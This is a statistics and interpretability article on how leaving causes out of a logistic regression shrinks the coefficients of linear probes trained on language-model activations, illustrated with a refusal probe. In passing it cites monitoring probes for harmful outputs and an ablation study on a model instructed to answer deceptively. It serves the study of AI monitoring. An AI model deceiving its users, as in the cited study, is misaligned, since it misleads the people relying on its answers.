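# Omitted causes and the size of estimated effects in neural-network probes and feature attributions

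## Probes, yes-or-no outcomes and causes left out of the analysis

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a sentence in the input being true or a language model refusing a request. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, and AI safety researchers use them as alarms. Researchers also use them as evidence about what happens inside a model. This second use requires more care because researchers tend to treat the probe's weights as a measure of how much each internal feature matters.

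Most linear probes are logistic regressions. Statisticians in medicine, economics and sociology have found that leaving a cause of the outcome out of a logistic regression shrinks the coefficients of the remaining causes toward zero, even when the missing cause is unrelated to them. Leaving an unrelated cause out of an ordinary linear regression does not have this effect. Nobody seems to have measured the shrinkage directly in probes of a network's internals, so we can judge how much it matters there only from algebra and from evidence in related settings.

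### Logistic regression

*Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2009), a paper for sociologists, uses the example of people who choose whether to join a collective action. Each person has a hidden score, an unobserved taste for taking part, and joins if that score is above zero. Of two people who stay at home, one may be nearly persuaded while the other would never go, but the data show the same "no" for both.

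The score is a sum of the measured causes, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a noise term for everything else. With a single cause x:

score = a + b·x + noise, and the outcome is "yes" when the score is above zero.

Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, spell out the step from score to probability. The score is above zero when the noise is greater than −(a + b·x). Since the noise is symmetric around zero, that is exactly as likely as the noise being smaller than a + b·x. Logistic regression assumes a particular bell-shaped curve for the noise, the standard logistic distribution, and the probability p of a "yes" then comes out as

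p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x))), or equivalently log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x.

The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. It is zero at a probability of one half and has no upper or lower limit. When x rises by one unit, the log-odds rise by the coefficient b.

The data show only whether the score is above or below zero, so multiplying the whole score by three would not change any "yes" or "no". The analyst therefore has to fix the scale, and logistic regression does this by assuming that the noise has a variance of about 3.29. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, calls such restrictions "a matter of convenience, not of conviction".

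Mood's own numbers show what a coefficient means. She built an artificial set of data in which going to university depends on IQ and on sex, girls being much more likely to go. IQ is on a scale centred at zero. The fitted equation is

log-odds of going to university = −1.01 + 0.99·IQ + 2.00·(1 for a girl, 0 for a boy).

An effect that is constant in log-odds is large in probability near one half and small near zero or one. For example, the coefficient for IQ is 0.99 for both boys and girls. A boy of average IQ has log-odds of −1.01, a probability of 0.27, and one extra unit of IQ raises that probability to 0.50, an increase of 23 percentage points. For a girl of average IQ, the same extra unit raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, an increase of 15 points.

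### Leaving a cause out

Linear regression is the benchmark. Suppose a continuous outcome, such as a wage, depends on two causes, x₁ and x₂, with coefficients b₁ and b₂, but the analyst has measured only x₁. If the two causes are unrelated, a regression on x₁ alone still gives b₁ on average. The missing cause becomes part of the noise, so omitting it only makes the estimate less precise.

If the causes are correlated, the estimated effect of x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂. When x₂ rises by g on average with each unit of x₁, the regression gives b₁ + b₂·g instead of b₁. With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2, the estimate is 2 if g = 0.5, twice the true effect, and zero if g = −0.5. This is confounding, and it can bias an estimate in either direction. Norton and Dowd stress that it is a separate problem from the shrinkage in logistic regression, and in one respect worse, because it distorts every quantity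 an analyst might compute from the coefficients, including effects on probability.

So the working rule from linear regression is to worry about missing causes only when they are correlated with the measured ones. Mood quotes a standard reference work for sociologists that carried the rule straight over to logistic regression. Her university data show that it does not carry over. IQ and sex are uncorrelated in them, yet when she refitted the equation without sex, the coefficient of IQ fell from 0.99 to 0.80. (Econometricians call the ratio of the two, here about 0.81, the rescaling factor.)

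### Activations and the probes trained on them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a long list of numbers called the activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the activation that researchers usually probe as the value of that total at one layer and one position.

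Training a probe takes a collection of activations with known labels. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) the label is how an AI agent's attempt at a task turned out. The researchers cut each attempt short after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn and replayed the text so far through the 40-layer model. They recorded the activation at the last token, a list of 2,048 numbers, at four depths in the network. Then they fitted a logistic regression in which each of the 2,048 numbers has its own weight:

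log-odds of the outcome = c + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈.

Fitting the probe adjusts its weights until the predicted probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Researchers then test the probe on tasks that were not used for fitting. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the predicted log-odds rise fastest.

A probe with this many weights can easily memorise its examples, so the researchers added a penalty on large weights, as is common practice. This penalty pulls weights toward zero even when no causes are omitted, so anyone looking for attenuation by omission in a real probe would have to separate the two effects.

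### Concept probes and behaviour probes

The same arithmetic applies to very different labels. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) lists some that researchers have used: whether a statement is factual, whether the model will make something up, whether it will refuse, and whether its current answer to a problem is correct. A concept probe's label describes the input, such as whether a sentence in the prompt is true, while a behaviour probe's label describes something the model goes on to do, such as refuse.

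Probes for truth and probes for refusal differ in the direction of cause and effect, but the fitting procedure does not account for this. A sentence about Paris is true or false before the model processes it, and the sentence produces the activation. A refusal comes after the activation and results from it.

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction in brain recordings. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) describes a chain from stimulus to brain state to response. A decoder that infers from a recording which ear a sound was played to works from effect to cause, while one that predicts which hand a person will move works from cause to effect. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what each kind of decoder can establish. They state that their rules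 hold for any such model trained on experimental data, which would include probes.

Predicting a response from features is not a reliable way to identify its causes. A feature can help to predict a response without causing it, because a hidden factor affects both. A decoder can also leave out a real cause. If one feature affects the response only through a second feature, and the decoder already includes the second, the first adds no information.

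By definition, omitting causes can make a probe's coefficient understate a feature's effect only if the feature can affect the outcome. Features of the activation can be among the causes of a refusal, so it makes sense to ask whether a probe's coefficient understates the effect of one of them. In a concept probe, the features are consequences of the label. For example, changing a network's activations does not change whether a sentence about Paris is true. A coefficient may still change when the analyst drops a feature, but this doesn't mean the probe understated an effect on the label, since the features have none.

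Good predictions do not reveal which kind of relation a probe has picked up. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained some probes on labels inherited from a dataset of harmful and harmless text and others on labels for what the model itself had done. They then tested both on the model's actual responses. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the probe with dataset labels ranked a harmful response above a harmless one about 96% of the time, and the probe with behaviour labels about 97%. (These probes were non-linear, so their weights are not log-odds coefficients, but the comparison of labels does not depend on that.)

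### Changing the activation

Researchers can overwrite a network's internal state and let the computation continue, which they can rarely do with a brain. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction may be a probe's weight vector, or the difference between the average activation on prompts that the model refuses and on prompts that it answers. Ablation removes the component of h along a direction w, giving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and leaves the rest unchanged.

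Feature attribution divides a model's output among the input features, such as the words of a prompt, giving each a score for how much it contributed. The same methods can score internal features.

### What "driver of behaviour" can mean

People who use these tools often say they have found what drives a behaviour. This can mean at least three things, and the argument about missing causes leads to a different conclusion for each. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them using the example of refusal.

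The weakest claim is that a feature predicts refusal, meaning that knowing its value helps someone guess whether the model will refuse. A successful probe establishes this. From such a probe, Joshi and colleagues would accept the conclusion that refusal is decodable from the probed layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

"Driver" can also mean a feature whose change would have altered the outcome in a given case. For example, if a model complied with a harmful request, the feature was a driver in this sense if a different value would have made the model refuse. This finding applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a causal model of how the causes relate to one another.

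The claim may instead be about whether the model's refusal rate rises when researchers set the feature to some value across a whole set of prompts. A positive result shows that intervening on the feature changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the feature is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect would hold under a new kind of jailbreak.

If we read the coefficients in the university example as causal effects, an extra unit of IQ adds 0.99 to every student's hidden score. That moves a student at −0.5 across the line, but not a student at −3. The average rate rises by the share of students who cross, which was 23 in 100 for boys of average IQ.

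An intervention can change many individual answers without changing the overall rate much, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a version of Google's Gemma model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and then ablated 16 internal features. On 800 statements, the model's answer changed from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" 4 times, so the rate of "True" answers fell by about 10 percentage points. If the same 90 flips had split evenly between the two directions, the rate would not have changed, although just as many individual answers would have.

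A researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without an edit, which makes it possible to test some claims about single cases. Researchers can't do this with a student, who can't live through the same year twice with two different IQs. Joshi and colleagues are still wary of such claims about networks, and regard claims about edits that nobody has carried out as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

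### The question and three answers to it

When a probe or attribution method gives a feature a small score for a yes-or-no behaviour, is the score too small because the analysis leaves out other causes of the behaviour?

One view is that omitted causes are a problem for probes, because the algebra of logistic regression applies to probes as it does to surveys, and the fitted weight will understate the feature's effect when the other causes are held fixed. A second view is that this shrinkage is real but harmless, because the smaller coefficient correctly describes how the overall rate of the behaviour changes with the feature while the other causes vary as they normally do. A third view is that the worry is misplaced, because probe weights show what can be read from an activation, not what affects the output. Consistent with this, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*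 (2026) found that the change a probe implies can differ from the estimated effect of an intervention in sign as well as in size.

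## The view that leaving out causes makes measured effects look smaller

When an analyst leaves a cause out of a logistic regression, its influence on the hidden score becomes part of the noise, which increases the noise variance. The model still fixes that variance at about 3.29, so fitting it shrinks the scale of the hidden score, and with it the remaining coefficients.

### The rescaling factor

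Cramer derives the size of the shrinkage for two causes, x₁ and x₂, that are unrelated to each other and to the noise:

score = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + noise.

Logistic regression sets the standard deviation of the noise, C, to π/√3, which is the square root of 3.29, or about 1.81. Probit regression, a close relative that assumes normally distributed noise, sets C to 1. This is why logistic coefficients are roughly 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients on the same data, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out.

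Now suppose the analyst has no data on x₂. Everyone's score is the same as before, but the contribution of x₂ now counts as noise:

new noise = noise + b₂·(x₂ − average of x₂).

(The average of x₂ goes into the constant.) Because x₂ is unrelated to the old noise, the variances add up, and the new noise has a variance of C² + b₂²·var(x₂). In a linear regression the derivation would end here, with b₁ unchanged. A logistic or probit regression requires noise with a standard deviation of C, so we have to divide the whole equation by the ratio in which the noise has grown. The coefficient of x₁ becomes

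b₁ × 1/√(1 + b₂²·var(x₂)/C²).

The multiplier, or rescaling factor, is below 1 whenever x₂ has any effect, and it falls as that effect or the variance of x₂ rises. The same factor multiplies the coefficient of every cause that remains in the equation, so these coefficients keep their signs and relative sizes.

We can try the formula on Mood's university data, where the omitted cause was sex. Half the students are girls, so the 0-or-1 variable for sex has a variance of 0.25, and its coefficient is 2.00. That makes b₂²·var(x₂) equal to 1, and the predicted factor is 1/√(1 + 1/3.29), or 0.88. The actual factor was 0.81. The formula underestimates the shrinkage because it includes the variance of the noise but not its shape. Logistic noise plus a jump of 2 for every girl is no longer logistic, but the model is fitted as if it were.

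### Simulated data

Cramer used simulations to measure how much the shape matters. He generated 3,000 observations in which two unrelated causes each had a true coefficient of 1 and the same variance as the noise. Leaving out one of them doubles the noise variance, so the formula predicts a factor of 1/√2, about 0.71 (Cramer writes 0.70). He fitted the logistic regression with and without the second cause and repeated this 100 times. The first cause's coefficient averaged 1.000 with the second cause included and 0.664 without it.

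The omitted cause in that run was normally distributed. Cramer then tried five other distributions with the same variance. Four of them gave average coefficients between 0.677 and 0.695, close to the prediction. The fifth, a cause with two equally common values, lowered the coefficient to 0.606. Mood's data show the same pattern, and the omitted cause there was also evenly split. This could matter for language models, because many plausible causes of their behaviour are either present or absent, such as a particular instruction in the prompt.

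The shrinkage can be much larger. In *Log Odds and Ends*, Norton (2012) simulated 10,000 observations of a continuous outcome with several unrelated causes, then created a yes-or-no version that recorded only whether the outcome was above zero. A linear regression on the continuous outcome gave the cause of interest a coefficient of exactly 0.5, with or without two of the other causes in the equation. A probit regression on the yes-or-no version gave 0.11 without those two causes, 0.12 with the weaker one added and 0.50 with both.

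### The same effect in a table of percentages

The shrinkage does not depend on the hidden score, which is only a modeling convenience. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, derives a rescaling factor of the same form by adding an unmeasured cause directly to the log-odds and averaging over it. The shrinkage can be shown even more simply with four percentages.

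Willard, Golchi and Moodie (2022), in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials*, describe a hypothetical trial in which a coin flip decides who gets a treatment. Half the participants also have some other characteristic that affects the outcome. The treatment multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 5, and the characteristic multiplies them by 10. Someone with neither has even odds. The resulting percentages are:

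| | "Yes" without treatment | "Yes" with treatment | Odds without | Odds with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic absent | 50.0% | 83.3% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Characteristic present | 90.9% | 98.0% | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Everyone | 70.5% | 90.7% | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The odds ratio is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it, and logistic regression estimates its logarithm. The odds ratio is 5 both for people with the characteristic and for people without it, but 4.1 for the two groups together. Confounding cannot explain the difference, because the coin flip makes the characteristic equally common among treated and untreated people.

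Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. A measure is collapsible if, when there is no confounding and every subgroup has the same value, the combined table also has that value. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) states that if the second cause affects the outcome and is unrelated to the treatment, the odds ratio within subgroups must be farther from 1 than the overall odds ratio, unless the overall ratio is 1.

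Kenah (2025), in *Rothman diagrams*, explains the direction with a diagram that plots each subgroup as a point, with its risk without treatment on the horizontal axis and its risk with treatment on the vertical axis. If treatment has no effect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points with an odds ratio of 5 form a curve that bulges away from the diagonal. When two subgroups lie at different points on this curve, their average lies on the straight line between them, which is closer to the diagonal, so the combined odds ratio is less than 5. Lines of equal risk difference are straight, so averaging subgroups with the same risk difference leaves it unchanged. Neuhaus and Jewell (1991), in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates*, had already traced the direction of the bias to the geometry of the function that links the causes to the probability.

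Kenah's drawing also shows when the discrepancy is large. The omitted cause has to be strong, so that the subgroups are far apart, and the odds ratio has to be far enough from 1 for the curve to bend sharply. His example uses a survey of women in Newcastle, England, with smoking as the exposure and death within 20 years as the outcome. Age is a very strong cause of death. A model with two age groups gives smokers an odds ratio of 1.54 in each group. In a population with about equal numbers of younger and older women, and with smoking unrelated to age, the overall odds ratio would be 1.23. Omitting age would therefore reduce the regression coefficient, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio, by more than half, from 0.43 to 0.21.

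The shrinkage also depends on how common the outcome is, which the rescaling factor leaves out. Under the formula, the coefficient in the table above should fall to 0.84 of its value, but it falls only to 0.87 because most people in the trial have a "yes". If we lower everyone's odds by a factor of 1,000, so that fewer than 2% have a "yes", the odds ratio within each group is still 5 and the overall ratio is 4.93, so there is almost no shrinkage. When an outcome is rare, its odds nearly equal its probability, and ratios of probabilities are collapsible. Omitted causes may therefore shrink a probe's coefficients much less than the formula suggests if the model shows the probed behaviour on only one prompt in a thousand.

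### Why unrelated causes still matter

Logistic and probit regression come from insecticide experiments, in which researchers controlled the conditions and hardly had to think about omitted causes. The problem became relevant when social scientists and epidemiologists began using the methods on survey data. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, reviewed what they had written about it and found only a few isolated articles.

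According to the economist Lung-Fei Lee, leaving out a cause does not bias the remaining coefficients if the omitted and measured causes are unrelated among cases with the same outcome (*Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*, 1980; journal version 1982). It is not enough for them to be unrelated in the population as a whole. In the journal version, Lee remarked in an aside that if they are unrelated only in that sense, the omission biases the coefficients of a yes-or-no model toward zero.

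The hypothetical trial illustrates the difference between the two conditions. Among all participants, treatment and the other characteristic are unrelated. Among those with a "yes", 65% of the untreated people have the characteristic, compared with 54% of the treated people. Someone who reached a "yes" without the treatment is more likely to have had help from the other cause. When the analyst cannot see that cause, some of its work makes the untreated group look better than it would otherwise, and the treatment seems to matter less. (Norton describes his simulated data as meeting Lee's condition, but his logistic coefficients also rise when he adds the omitted causes, so the data cannot meet it.)

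Two papers of the mid-1980s gave the result its present form. Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi (1984), working in medicine, studied randomised experiments, where the treatment is unrelated to everything else by design. Greenland and colleagues credit them with showing which regressions are distorted by leaving out a cause unrelated to the treatment. The estimated effect is generally distorted, including when the regression models the log-odds, unless the regression models the outcome's average directly, as linear regression does, or the logarithm of that average. Cramer judges that two economists, Yatchew and Griliches (1985), were the first to give the simple derivation from growing noise. They also introduced the name "rescaling factor".

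### What the argument assumes

The shrinkage requires a yes-or-no outcome, and researchers are less bound to one when they study a language model than when they study a student. Before a model produces its next word, it computes a probability for every possible word, so a researcher can often measure how close it came to starting a refusal. A linear regression on the log-odds of a refusal's first word would have a continuous outcome, and leaving out an unrelated cause would not shrink its coefficients. However, many behaviours take more than one word to identify, and researchers usually train probes on yes-or-no labels.

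The omitted cause also has to be unrelated to the measured ones. Otherwise, confounding also biases the estimate and can cancel the attenuation. Greenland and colleagues construct an example without confounding in which the odds ratio is 2.67 in each subgroup and 2.25 overall. They then reduce the share of untreated people who have the second cause from 50% to 40%, and the overall odds ratio rises to 2.67, the same as in the subgroups. An analyst who added the second cause to the equation would see no change in the coefficient and might conclude that the cause was irrelevant, although it affects the outcome and confounds the comparison.

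Some economists object that it makes no sense to call a measured cause unrelated to "the" omitted causes, because there is more than one way to define what has been left out. *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016) takes this objection from Pratt and Schlaifer (1988). Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, with x₁ and x₂ unrelated. If we define z = x₁ + x₂, we can describe exactly the same data by saying that the score is z plus noise. In the first description, x₁ has an effect of 1 and the omitted cause x₂ is unrelated to it, so the estimate for x₁ is too small. In the second, x₁ has no effect once z is fixed and the omitted cause z is correlated with it, so the estimate is too large.

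The objection seldom causes trouble in surveys, because IQ and sex naturally count as separate causes. Networks have no equally natural division into features. Researchers who choose different directions in activation space as the features may disagree about whether the omitted ones are related to the measured one, and therefore about whether its coefficient is too small. An experiment can settle what happens when someone changes x₁, but only after they have decided what to hold fixed.

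Finally, the smaller coefficient understates the effect only if the analyst wants the conditional effect, which is the effect of the feature with the other causes held fixed. The same coefficient can still give nearly the right average partial effect, the average change in the probability of the outcome per unit of the feature. The view that attenuation is harmless is based on this.

### A probe for refusal

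Consider a language model whose refusals depend on two features of its activations. Let f₁ track how harmful a request is and f₂ track how strict the operator's instructions are. Both features have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, they are unrelated across the prompts, and

log-odds of refusal = 1·f₁ + 2·f₂.

A researcher has found the direction for f₁ but doesn't know about f₂. She reads the value of f₁ from each activation, records whether the model refused, and fits a probe with a single feature:

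log-odds of refusal = c + w·f₁.

The model and its equation are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a simulation by Mood, who generated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations for each of three strengths of the omitted cause. The true coefficient of the measured cause was always 1. The last column of the table converts her average estimates into the probe's estimate of the factor by which one unit of f₁ multiplies the odds of refusal. The correct factor with f₂ held fixed is 2.72.

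| Coefficient of the omitted feature | w from the formula | w in Mood's simulation | Odds multiplier implied by the simulated w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.84 |

In our example the omitted feature has a coefficient of 2, so the researcher gets a weight of about 0.61 for f₁, whose conditional effect is 1. If both features are at zero on a prompt and the model refuses half the time, raising f₁ by one unit while f₂ stays at zero would bring the refusal rate to 73%. Using the probe's weight instead would give an estimate of 65%.

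The omitted causes can each be weak, because their contributions to the noise add up. According to the formula, omitting one feature with a coefficient of 0.5 reduces the weight by about 4%. Omitting ten unrelated features of that strength reduces it by a quarter, and omitting a hundred reduces it by two thirds. The argument is therefore more worrying for networks than for surveys, since an activation may carry very many features that each affect a behaviour a little.

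We can only infer how much of this carries over to real probes. A one-feature probe is an ordinary logistic regression, so the shrinkage follows if the three assumptions hold. We would have to find out for each behaviour whether they hold and how strong the omitted causes are. Mood chose her coefficients because they are common in social research, and there is no comparable survey of effect sizes for features of a network. The example also assumes that f₂ is absent from the probe, but a probe trained on the whole activation may already include it.

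### Comparing coefficients

Attenuation doesn't change the signs of coefficients or the ratios between them, so it is not a serious problem for an analyst who only wants to know the direction of a feature's effect or which of several features in one probe matters most. It is a bigger problem when comparing coefficients from different regressions, which may differ in how much variation they leave unexplained.

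Allison illustrates this with the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists who were assistant professors at American universities. He fitted a separate logistic regression for each sex to predict promotion. The coefficient for the number of published articles was 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women, a statistically significant difference. Each additional article therefore seemed to raise a man's odds of promotion in a given year by nearly 8% and a woman's by about 3.5%, as if universities gave women less credit for their publications.

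Women's coefficients may also have been smaller because their careers varied more in ways that the data did not capture, as other research suggested. More unexplained variation would shrink all of their coefficients together, and the coefficients for the other measured causes, such as years in the job and the prestige of the department, were also smaller for women. Allison fitted a model in which every cause had the same underlying effect for both sexes and only the amount of noise differed. The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 26% lower for men than for women. Allowing the effects themselves to differ did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13), and the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant either. The gap between 0.074 and 0.034 is therefore not good evidence that universities treated men and women differently. This does not prove that they treated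 them alike, and Allison warned against drawing conclusions about promotion from such a simplified analysis.

Mood extended the warning to comparisons between samples, between years and between equations that include different causes. Researchers often add a control variable to see how much of an effect it "accounts for". In a linear regression, if the coefficient stays the same after they add the control, this suggests that the control accounts for none of the effect. In a logistic regression, the control also reduces the noise, which pushes the coefficient up and may hide a real reduction. Kuha and Mills, who re-examine comparisons between groups, write that the belief that there is a problem is widespread. Sociologists have also acted on it, and in 2017 Mood reported a widespread change in how they present results from logistic regression.

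Medical researchers face the same problem when they move a coefficient from one analysis to another. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (van Amsterdam and Ranganath, 2023) discusses tools that predict how much a patient with breast cancer or heart disease would benefit from a treatment. Some of these tools take the odds ratio from a randomised trial and insert it into an equation that also includes the patient's other characteristics. Trials usually report the overall odds ratio, but the equation needs the odds ratio with those characteristics held fixed, which is farther from 1. The mismatch is greatest when the other characteristics have strong effects, which is also when a personal prediction is most useful.

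Pooling many studies doesn't remove the error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines meta-analyses that combine trials in mixed populations with trials in more uniform ones. The mixed trials give odds ratios closer to 1, even if the treatment works equally well on everyone. Meta-analysts often allow the true effect to vary at random between studies, but this doesn't correct the error in the mixed trials, because that error always goes in the same direction.

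Each of these comparisons has a counterpart in work on probes, although nobody has yet shown that attenuation explains a published difference between probes. Suppose the researcher fits her one-feature probe before and after developers fine-tune the model, and the weight of f₁ falls from 0.84 to 0.61. She might conclude that the model has become less sensitive to harm. In the table above, the same fall occurs when the effect of harm stays at 1 and the effect of the omitted feature doubles from 1 to 2. Fine-tuning may have only increased the effect of the operator's instructions on the model.

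The same thing can happen between layers. A researcher might find a feature for strictness at layer 20 and include it in the probe there, but fail to find one at layer 10. The weight of the harm feature would then be 0.61 at layer 10 and 1 at layer 20. Someone who plotted the weights against depth would see the influence of harm growing through the network, when only the list of measured features had grown. (Activations also tend to differ in overall size between layers, which changes the weights for an unrelated reason, so a fair comparison has to put the features on a common scale first.)

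Even within one layer of one model, the weight of f₁ can differ between datasets, because the variance of an omitted feature depends on the prompts. If every prompt comes with the same operator's instructions, f₂ hardly varies and the weight of f₁ is close to 1. If the prompts mix strict and lenient instructions, the weight drops to 0.61. A varied dataset usually makes a probe more reliable on new prompts, but here it also moves the weight further from the conditional effect.

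Allison's test offers a partial remedy. The analyst must assume that at least one cause has the same underlying effect in both groups, and then uses that cause to estimate how much the unexplained variation differs. That assumption would be hard to justify for any particular feature of a network. A rougher check is to see whether all the weights change in the same proportion. If three features have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one model and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in another, a difference in unexplained variation could by itself explain the pattern. It could not if the third weight in the second model were −0.2, because attenuation cannot reverse a sign.

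## The view that the smaller coefficient is the right answer to another question

In the refusal example, the probe that used only the harm feature had a weight of 0.61 instead of 1, so it estimated a 65% chance of refusal for a prompt one unit above average harm, instead of 73%. The 73% figure is correct when the operator's instructions are of average strictness. But the strictness of the instructions varied across the researcher's prompts, and the model refuses about 65% of the prompts that are one unit above average in harm. The weight of 0.61 therefore describes her prompts correctly, and it misleads only if it is read as the effect of harm with the instructions held fixed.

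### Why the average effect survives

Unlike odds ratios, differences in probability can be averaged across groups to give the overall difference. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove that the amount by which a treatment raises the overall risk is always the average of the amounts within the groups, weighted by group size, even when those amounts differ.

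The same holds for a continuous feature x₁. At a given value of x₁, the probability of a "yes" rises steeply for some cases and slowly for others, depending on the omitted cause x₂. The mean of these slopes is the average partial effect. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, it equals the slope of the curve that relates the overall rate of "yes" to x₁, which an analyst can observe without knowing about x₂. The short regression, which omits x₂, then only has to fit this curve well to estimate the average partial effect.

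In one case it fits perfectly. The economist Jeffrey Wooldridge showed this in a 2002 textbook for probit regression with a normally distributed omitted cause, and Cramer retells the proof. Let Φ be the cumulative normal curve and φ its slope, the familiar bell curve. The full model is

probability of "yes" = Φ(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂),

where x₂ has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². For a single case, the slope with respect to x₁ is b₁·φ(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). To average it over x₂, we multiply it by the bell curve for x₂ and integrate. The product of two bell curves is again a bell curve, and after completing the square the result is

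average partial effect at x₁ = λb₁·φ(λb₁x₁), with λ = 1/√(1 + b₂²τ²).

Here λ is the rescaling factor, so λb₁ is the coefficient in the short probit regression. The right-hand side is the slope an analyst would calculate from that regression, which omits x₂. For example, if b₁, b₂ and τ are all 1 and x₁ = 0, the slope is 0.40 when x₂ = 0 but only 0.05 when x₂ = 2 or −2. The short regression gives 0.28, the average over all cases with x₁ = 0.

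The logit version of this integral has no known solution of the same kind, so Cramer used simulation. In the runs where leaving out x₂ lowered the coefficient of x₁ from 1.000 to 0.664, the average partial effect across the sample was 0.129 both with and without x₂ in the equation. With five other distributions for the omitted cause, the two averages never differed by more than 0.001, even for the evenly split cause that had shrunk the coefficient the most.

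In a logistic regression, the slope for a case with predicted probability p is the coefficient times p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Omitting x₂ makes the coefficient smaller but the average p(1 − p) larger, so the effect changes little. The average rises because the model can no longer identify the cases that are almost certain to be a "yes" or a "no", so its predictions move towards the middle. In one of Cramer's samples, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

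### How far the result extends

Norton and Dowd describe the result as proved for logit as well as probit, while Mood, in a 2017 paper, says that only simulations support it for logit. If x₁ is normally distributed, a short derivation settles the matter. Fitting a logistic regression gives predicted probabilities that have the same covariance with each feature as the actual outcomes have. For a normally distributed x₁, the covariance between x₁ and the height of a smooth curve, divided by the variance of x₁, equals the average slope of the curve (this is known as Stein's lemma). With enough data, the average partial effect across all cases is therefore

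covariance of x₁ with the outcome / variance of x₁,

whether or not the equation includes an unrelated x₂, and whatever the distribution of x₂. The same ratio is the coefficient in an ordinary linear regression on the 0-or-1 outcome. In simulations with a normally distributed x₁, Mood found that linear regression and the average partial effect from logistic regression agreed to three decimal places, for outcomes with overall rates from 50% to 98%.

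Probit regression does not match covariances in this way, because the fitting procedure gives some prediction errors more weight than others. It depends on the omitted cause having the right distribution. *Is neglected heterogeneity really an issue in binary and fractional regression models?* reports exceptions that fit this explanation, using theory and simulations. Leaving out an unrelated cause did not harm logit estimates of average partial effects in the sample, but it could bias estimates from probit and from log-log models, whose curve is not symmetric. Estimates of partial effects in the population were affected much more.

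Norton ran many simulations and found that marginal effects stayed about the same when other causes were omitted if the variables were normal, logistic or uniform, but not if they were highly skewed, such as the exponential of a normal variable. A network feature that is zero on most prompts and large on a few is also skewed, so its average partial effect could depend on what the probe leaves out, though this would need checking. The problem does not arise for a feature that is either present or absent. A logistic regression on that feature alone exactly reproduces the observed outcome rates with and without it, and the difference between those rates is the average effect.

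Working with probabilities can also change a comparison between groups. Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, recommend it because the arbitrary scale of the coefficients does not affect predicted probabilities. Mood used this approach on Allison's biochemists, among whom the coefficient for published articles was about twice as large for men as for women. She found that one more article raised a man's chance of promotion in a given year by 0.7 percentage points on average and a woman's by 0.3 points, a statistically significant difference. She calculated that the difference in unexplained variance accounted for less than 8% of the gap between the two coefficients. Men therefore did get more promotions per article than women, but Allison's doubt about the hidden score still applies to any claim about why.

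### Direction and ranking

Someone who uses a probe as an alarm has even less reason to worry about the smaller coefficient. Suppose the behaviour depends on a weighted sum of the features, s, and on an omitted cause unrelated to the features. Averaging over the omitted cause flattens the curve that relates s to the probability of the behaviour, but the curve still rises, so an activation with a higher s is still more likely to produce the behaviour.

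The fitted weights also have to recover s. If the features have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to the true ones, even though the fitted curve has the wrong shape. The features may be correlated. Paul Ruud, David Brillinger, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan proved results of this kind in the 1980s.

The proof relies on one property of these distributions. With all features centred at zero, the average of any other weighted sum, among cases with the same s, is a multiple of s. Suppose that the fitted weights pointed in some other direction. The probe's output would then be a multiple of s plus a remainder that averages zero at every value of s. Once we know s, the remainder carries no information about the outcome. It is pure noise in the prediction, and since the log-likelihood is a concave function of the prediction, noise can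 only make the fit worse. The best-fitting probe therefore has no remainder. (This holds for large samples and no penalty on large weights. A penalty can turn the direction.)

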